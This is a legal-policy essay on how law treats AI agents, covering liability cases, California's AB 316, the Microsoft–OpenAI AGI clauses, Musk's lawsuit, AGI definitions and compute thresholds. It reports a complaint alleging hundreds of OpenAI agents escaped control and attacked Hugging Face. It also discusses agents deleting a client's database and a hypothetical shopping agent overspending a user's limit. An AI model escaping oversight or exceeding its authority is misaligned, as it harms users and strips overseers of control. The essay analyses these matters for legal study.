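| 5 | Full automation | Handle every purchase alone |
| 6 | Autonomy | Change its own goals or field of use without outside control |

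Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" to mean level 5, and regard a system that changes its own goals or field of use as science fiction. Under the standard, then, a shopping assistant that never asks its user anything is automated but not autonomous. SAE International objects to calling cars "autonomous" for a similar reason.

The scale shows a buyer how much the user still has to do, which "agentic" does not. It works less well as a trigger for legal duties. Osmond and Jego warn that a rule limited to the top levels of an autonomy scale would create a safe harbour for less autonomous agents that can already plan and act. A company could also move a product down a level by adding a confirmation button that most users press without reading. Tesla's Level 2 classification raised the same difficulty, because what the human actually does may differ from their formal role.

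### Three cases about who is responsible

Courts have so far decided disputes about AI agents by looking for a responsible person or company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to request the discount before flying. When he sought the discount, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

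The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this submission "remarkable" and rejected it in February 2024. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) puts the award at $812.02 in damages and fees. The airline said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, but they could easily apply its reasoning because it does not depend on a theory of AI agency.

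In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged legal agent is the company Workday rather than its software. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law can apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him pursue the claim that Workday was such an agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, a job that a supplier of spreadsheets or email does not do.

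In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lin did not decide in either order whether the software had discriminated. If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor could be directly liable for decisions it makes on an employer's behalf, without any court having to treat software as a person.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI tool that buys things on Amazon for its users. The dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). A judge temporarily barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The court thought Amazon unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity,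 accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, so it does not finally decide Amazon's claims.

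The Ninth Circuit's view is close to the Restatement's because it treats the software as something the user operates. This view helps users who want to choose their own shopping software. It may help them less when the software makes a mistake, because a shop can argue that a user who "accesses" the site through an agent also places orders through that agent.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

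A California statute rules out arguments like Air Canada's. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute, Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The Senate committee cited *Moffatt* as an attempt at this defence but knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, so the law is mainly preventive. It also creates no new claim, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground for liability.

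Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. After clarifying amendments in September 2025, the final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, about foreseeability, and that someone else was partly at fault.

Suppose a company's AI maintenance agent deletes a client's database. The company may not argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted by itself. But it may argue that:

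- the files were already corrupt, so the agent did not cause the loss;
- no careful company could have foreseen the deletion;
- the client had ignored an instruction to keep backups.

Autonomy could become relevant again through foreseeability, because the company may argue that the agent's behaviour was unprecedented. Blycha and colleagues answer that, under ordinary negligence principles, a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If AI agents are known to exceed their instructions and destroy data, one agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Each published incident strengthens this answer, though a court could still accept that a new kind of failure was unforeseeable.

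AB 316 also uses a vague word, "autonomy", without making the rule depend on it. Its definition of AI covers systems with any level of autonomy, so a court can apply the rule without deciding whether a product was "agentic", and a defendant gains nothing by proving that its software was highly autonomous.

### Autonomy in California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of "autonomous AI agents" that left OpenAI's research environment in July and continued the attack for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80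 times during testing.

In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI knew autonomy was a danger. It says the company tested models that could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, removed some of their safeguards, and did not monitor them adequately. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also attributes the agents' conduct to the company by referring to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

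A possible weakness of this approach is that the state also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably", which OpenAI could use to argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack. The state can reply, like Blycha and colleagues, that it only needs to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. That reply will be hard to rebut if the state proves the 80 earlier losses of control and enough of them came before July.

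California is suing OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It does not need to base its claim on AB 316, which only removes a defence. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to stronger safeguards since the attack. Saying that every major lab has identified the challenge could hurt OpenAI in court, because it makes the challenge easier to call foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

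### An order the user did not want

Suppose Maya tells her shopping assistant to reorder coffee and spend no more than $20. The assistant orders 24 bags for $288 from an online shop and pays with her saved card. The shop doesn't know about the limit. American law could treat the assistant in three ways.

| Treatment | Main question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Did Maya's software send the order? | She owes $288, unless the shop should have noticed the mistake |
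| "Electronic agent" | Can the law attribute the program's action to her? | Probably the same, even though no person reviewed the order |
| Legal agent | Did she authorise the order, or lead the shop to think she had? | She owes nothing, unless there was apparent authority or she accepts the order afterwards |

If the assistant is a tool, Maya has in effect placed the order herself. A court might release her from it if the shop knew or should have known about the mistake, but an order for 24 bags could easily come from an office. An order for 24,000 bags would be more suspicious. As Blycha and colleagues describe *Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, the court held a company to the consequences of its algorithm's conduct even if no human had foreseen the particular transactions.

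"Electronic agent" is a term from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, and from the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. It means a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The official commentary on the model law treats the program as a tool, and despite the name it is not a legal agent. The statutes mainly prevent people from escaping a contract just because a machine made it. The federal act still requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

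The model law also lets an individual undo certain errors made in dealing with another party's electronic agent. If Maya had typed "24" instead of "2" into the shop's automated checkout, and the checkout had given her no chance to correct it, she could cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the coffee unused. It is less clear that this right applies when her own assistant made the error.

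If the assistant were a legal agent, the $20 limit would mean it had no actual authority to spend $288, so the shop would have to prove apparent authority. The shop could point to Maya's saved card, and its case would be stronger if she had paid for similar large orders before. She would also be liable if she learned what had happened and kept the coffee, because a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards. Otherwise the shop would bear the loss because it could not recover anything from the software, which is Chesterman's objection on a small scale. In California the shop might also argue that AB 316 stops Maya from blaming her assistant, but it is uncertain whether an unpaid bill counts as "harm" under that law.

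*Mobley* suggests that a court could also treat the company that runs the assistant as Maya's legal agent. The company could then owe her loyalty and have to compensate her for ignoring the limit, and unlike the software it would have money to pay. However, its terms of service would probably deny any such relationship, and the Ninth Circuit's view that the user acts through the software also weighs against finding one. Maya's best protection is therefore an assistant that cannot spend more than $20 without asking her. If it had asked and she had approved the 24 bags, she would have authorised the order under all three treatments.

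## AGI as a term in contracts, lawsuits and bills

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The two companies repeatedly changed who would decide this and what would happen as a result. In April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI and used a date and a cap instead.

### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion over time, according to Murray and Andhov (2026), *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, whose investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft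 could build products on OpenAI's existing models but would have no commercial rights to anything that counted as AGI.

The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. It runs to 36 pages and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and just as vague. The Charter refers to "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might qualify together, whereas the contract requires a single system. That small difference could have mattered in court, because lawyers could have argued about whether a thousand copies of one model, each with different tools, are one system or many.

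OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with it, feared that it would do so too late. The decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. Most of the board's members then left. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) argued that the new board had "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because the finding would end Microsoft's rights to the latest models.

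In 2023 Musk's worry was probably the more realistic one. By his account, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, so a board that cut Microsoft off would have put OpenAI at risk. Microsoft's worry became more realistic as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers. The definition did little to prevent either kind of abuse, because a board could defend almost any answer by choosing how to measure "most" work.

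### The $100 billion test

A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison quotes a summary of a December 2024 report on the agreement by The Information, a technology news site, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

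This test makes more sense as a repayment term than as a definition of intelligence. A mediocre system that sold a lot of advertising might qualify, even though a very capable one that OpenAI gave away never would. Microsoft had invested in exchange for a capped return, and the test let it keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn that return.

Despite its precise figure, the $100 billion test required a forecast, because it was about the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI had more than $20 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Murray and Andhov. Even if all of it had been profit, OpenAI would have needed about five such years to reach $100 billion. But if the company had wanted to end Microsoft's rights, it could have projected rapid growth and argued that its current models were already able to generate that profit. Microsoft could have answered with a lower projection.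 The reported wording doesn't show whose forecast would have counted.

### The expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI reorganised into a more conventional business. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI.

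A lot of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and the payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. If the percentage applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, each year of delay would have been worth about $4 billion to Microsoft.

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI also apparently had little to lose by declaring early, since the payments would have continued if the panel disagreed. Microsoft's best strategy would have been to press for panellists who took a demanding view of "most economically valuable work". The announcement did not name the experts or explain how the companies would choose them. *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*,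 published in Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, called the arrangement "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

The October agreement's time limit on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was harder to manipulate. Access would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so a dispute about AGI could change the end date by a few years at most.

Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the concept. The Decoder reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then.

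### From AGI to a date and a cap

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion (Foley, 2026). The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own terms still applied, and that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it used the Charter's wording, the profit test or some combination. The later release of the 2019 contract did not settle this, because the 2023 agreement may have changed the definition.

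Two months later, the companies amended the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

| What Microsoft has | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
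| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is almost certainly right for the payments and the exclusivity, but less certain for the research methods, because the announcement does not use the word "AGI" or mention the panel.

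Both companies can still try to gain from the new terms, for example by arguing about which sales count as revenue or by moving a sale from December 2030 to January 2031. But accountants and courts routinely handle such disputes, and settling them doesn't require deciding how intelligent a model is.

The companies may have had commercial reasons to drop the clause, whether or not they could define AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, and Heath thinks this mattered more to it than what AGI meant. One of the analysts Foley quotes thinks Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Still, two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake had several chances to write a workable test for AGI, and they ended up with terms that do not need one.

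### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He alleged that Altman and others had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He sought the same ruling on Q*, a project he knew about only from press reports.

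His evidence was mainly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test, and it got 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

The quotation was embarrassing for Microsoft, but the words "yet still incomplete" count against Musk. The exam results are also limited as evidence, because passing the bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job. GPT-4 arguably met the description of AGI in Musk's complaint, a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". But the contract required a highly autonomous system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work, and GPT-4 fell far short of that. Musk's case was also weakened because the contract left the decision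 to OpenAI's board and he was not a party to it.

The claim never went to trial. If it had, a jury would in effect have had to define AGI, which the technology writer Siegler called "wild". Musk dropped the state case in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court that August. By the trial in spring 2026, the main claims were that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

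AGI came up at the trial without anyone having to define it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that OpenAI's founders had discussed a commercial arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". That would have been another important consequence with no test for whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2025) was just as loose in its April 2025 counterclaims, which described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Read literally, this description covers a chess computer. It was only a summary in an introduction, but it shows how easily even the company's own lawyers can omit the qualifications in the Charter's definition.

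On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form covered only the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so the jury made no finding about OpenAI's conduct or AGI.

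Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to concern a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if he wins, the courts are unlikely to say what AGI means.

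### Two attempts to measure AGI

Researchers have proposed more precise definitions than the one in the Charter. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. It compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is measured against translators, not the general public. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", for systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and the paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 there.

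"Levels of AGI" suggests that "Competent AGI" comes closest to what many people had meant by AGI. Unlike OpenAI's Charter, it treats autonomy separately, so a system could be AGI even if people used it only as a tool. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to exclude such a system. The paper also leaves out most physical work. But it doesn't give a fixed list of tasks, so a contract based on its levels would have much the same problem as one based on "most economically valuable work".

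*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test draws on a psychological theory of human intelligence and covers ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing, speed and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored just under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

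A score is easier to check than a label, but its equal weights are a judgment call. A model that proves theorems no human could prove gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that matches a well-educated adult. A model with full marks on everything except lasting memory would score 90%, even though it would forget what an employer taught it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues do not let a system make up for this with workarounds such as searching saved notes. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare minds, but an employer may not care how an assistant remembers a client's name.

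The strongest models of late 2026 outperform most specialists at many kinds of programming and mathematics, but their abilities are still uneven. The table's answers on whether they would count as AGI are rough judgements, not published scores.

| Definition | Would they count? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2024 complaint | Yes | Broad ability is enough, and Musk already counted GPT-4 |
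| The 2019 contract | Probably not if physical work counts; arguable otherwise | How to measure "most" work |
| The reported profit test | Arguable | Whose profit forecast to believe |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Probably | Which tasks are on the list |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | The weakest of ten abilities, especially lasting memory |

The last two rows differ because they treat uneven ability differently. Under *Levels of AGI*, a system has to reach the standard on most tasks, so it can be poor at a few and still qualify. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, one serious weakness keeps a system below 100%, however good it is at everything else. The first approach is more useful to a government worried about job losses, because performance across most tasks matters more there. The second is more useful for deciding whether an AI could run a company for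 a year without help, since that depends more on its worst failing.

If the October 2025 agreement had defined AGI by the "Competent" level, OpenAI could plausibly have stopped paying Microsoft by now. If it had required a score of 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the payments would probably have continued. The choice between these definitions might therefore change the amount OpenAI pays by billions of dollars for the same software.

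A lab can also game both tests. It could train a model on material resembling the test questions to reach AGI sooner, or put off fixing a known weakness to reach it later. Private test questions would help with the first problem but not the second, because an outside tester can measure only the model the lab provides.

### AGI and superintelligence in federal legislation

The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual law that sets American defence policy, requires the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that might lead to AGI. The committee must consider how the technology may develop, what it would mean for military operations and what rival countries are doing, and the department must report to Congress. The Act does not use the term to impose licensing requirements or fines on companies.

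Vagueness does little harm here. If officials read "AGI" too broadly, they will study some systems that don't matter. They can also change their reading as the technology develops, which a company subject to a prohibition could not safely do.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

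The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", using three conditions that a system must meet together or be easy to modify to meet:

- It can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, in pursuit of broad goals.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

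A system can meet the second condition by *matching* people across most domains, a level many researchers would call AGI. The definition therefore covers far more systems than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The third condition narrows the definition again but is the hardest to prove, because it concerns what a system might do. The phrase about easy modification is a sensible precaution, since it would stop a developer from avoiding the definition by removing a component that any customer could put back.

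Hawley and Blumenthal's bill backs its testing duty with fines. The duty applies to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, which a developer can calculate in advance, so it does not depend on the contested definition of superintelligence. That definition affects government planning. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to prepare options for preventing or managing it, which could include nationalisation.

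That is a sensible division, but if officials proposed nationalising a company, the company would certainly dispute whether its system met all three conditions. Congress would still have to decide whether to act on the proposal, so the company would not lose its business through the definition alone.

### Whether legal texts should keep the term

The best reason to keep "AGI" in legal texts is that companies have declared it their goal. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated over the change for nearly a year. Deleting "AGI" from the mission because it was vague would remove part of what officials can hold the Foundation to. Charities often have vague purposes, such as relieving poverty, and regulators can still object when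 a charity spends its money on something plainly different.

"AGI" also refers to a combination of abilities that a narrower rule could miss. A test for one dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would not show whether a system could do most of a government department's work. Legislators worried about that possibility need a name for it, even an imprecise one.

The case for dropping the term "AGI" is strongest where someone gains or loses money or rights when AGI arrives, because each side then has a reason to stretch the definition. The developer usually knows more about the technology, so it has an advantage in arguing whether its own system qualifies. An expert panel reduces this advantage but still needs a standard to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it no longer suited them, but a legislature that put the term in a criminal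 statute would need to pass an amendment. Meanwhile, a company could face prosecution under a definition that experts read in opposite ways.

Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, but they have decided thousands of negligence cases that lawyers can use to advise clients. There are no such precedents for AGI as a legal trigger, and *Musk v. Altman* did not create one. Judges could build up a body of decisions in time, but the first companies to litigate would have almost no guidance.

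Drafters can keep "AGI" in mission statements and instructions to study the future, where a rough meaning is enough, but should leave it out of clauses that end a licence, stop a payment or impose a fine. If they still want a contract to depend on technical progress, they should name the tasks, the tester and the pass mark, and add a fixed date on which the rights end regardless. The October 2025 agreement had such a date for Microsoft's access to research methods, so a dispute over AGI could not have extended that access beyond 2030.

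## Compute thresholds in place of capability words

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have used a compute threshold to identify the most powerful AI models. The rule applies once the computation used to train a model passes a stated number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. If a law applied to "advanced" models instead, developers and officials would disagree about which models those were. A company also needs to know its legal duties before it spends months and a large budget on training.

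A compute threshold sets a default classification, so nobody has to argue about the vague wording for every new model, but it does not replace that wording entirely. In the EU, the European Commission still has broad leeway to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", a standard that Technology's Legal Edge describes as deliberately broad.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is:

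training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

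6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This amount of compute is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 operations and below California's threshold of 10^26. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

The developer can check the estimate against its hardware. Suppose it runs 16,000 chips for 65 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total also comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer plans its chips, parameters and tokens in advance, so it can usually tell before training whether it will exceed a threshold.

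Outsiders may find training compute harder to calculate, because some models use only part of their network for each token and the formula should then count only the parameters in use. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to whether the law covers it.

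### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. The provider of such a model must notify the AI Office without delay, according to the Commission, and must also act on risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

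This is a rebuttable presumption. When the provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission can reject the argument. Suppose a company wastes much of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP training run on poor data, and the model performs no better than others trained with a tenth of the compute. Test results showing this would probably be the company's best evidence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold on the basis of its capabilities.

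A lower figure helps to identify general-purpose models, which have lighter duties such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicator of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language or to generate images or video from text. It compares this figure with the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The formula gives a similar result of 9 × 10^22 FLOP for a billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The indicator is not an absolute rule. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft had set it lower, which would have covered more small models.

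The Commission also set a compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that a modifier's duties are limited to its modification. The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later versions remain the same model.

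A threshold of one-third of the original compute is high, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically needs less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore remove a model's safety training without coming near the threshold. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but the company would have had little warning that it might.

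The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU also amended the Act in 2026, but the amendments Xinhua reports delay the rules for high-risk systems and leave the compute thresholds unchanged. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still described the Act as the most concrete threshold regime in force.

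### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, combines a test for the model with a test for the company. A "frontier model" is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the test by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary.

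Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has fewer duties. It must publish basic information about the model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York reached almost the same test by amending its law. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a threshold of both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments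 on 27 March 2026 to bring the act into line with California's law. Her complaint shows that a precise threshold does not make the duties attached to it clear.

New York's amended act, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adopts California's $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

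The table applies the thresholds to three imaginary developers that operate in all three places, once New York's law is in force.

| Developer's revenue | Training compute | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| $100 million | 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Basic duties |
| $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | All duties |

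The number of real models in the last two rows is uncertain. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no existing model did. The leading labs have released several generations of models since October 2025, so the number is probably higher now. The disagreement shows that the public may not know which models exceed a threshold even when it is precise for the developer.

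California's officials spent much of late 2026 reviewing SB 53 without focusing on its thresholds. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on at least four possible amendments, including a "kill switch" and independent verification, but did not list the compute or revenue tests. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, those standards would apply regardless of the thresholds, even to a two-person start-up with a chatbot, which seems unlikely to be the intention.

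### How a fixed number loses touch with an ability

Legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26 because models trained with that much compute were likely to be unusually capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, such as better data and training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months.

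If an ability requires 10^25 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will require about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The table compares the different rates.

| Rate of improvement | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| Twofold every 16 months | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At the slowest rate, the threshold would be nearly three times too high after two years. At the fastest, a model with the same ability could be trained with less compute than even the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. A sixtyfold annual improvement is hard to believe as a long-run trend, but the range is too wide for a legislature to sensibly write a schedule of reductions into the statute.

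A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run of 10^26 operations, including companies well behind the leaders. The Reason Foundation similarly argues that a static threshold continues to cover older models after more efficient ones have overtaken them.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* argues that it has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover any model that could help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models may have to rise as those models use more compute. SB 53 takes the second approach. It directs officials to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", and the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks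 and need another law. This keeps the burden on small companies low, but models with a dangerous ability could fall outside the law once that ability becomes common.

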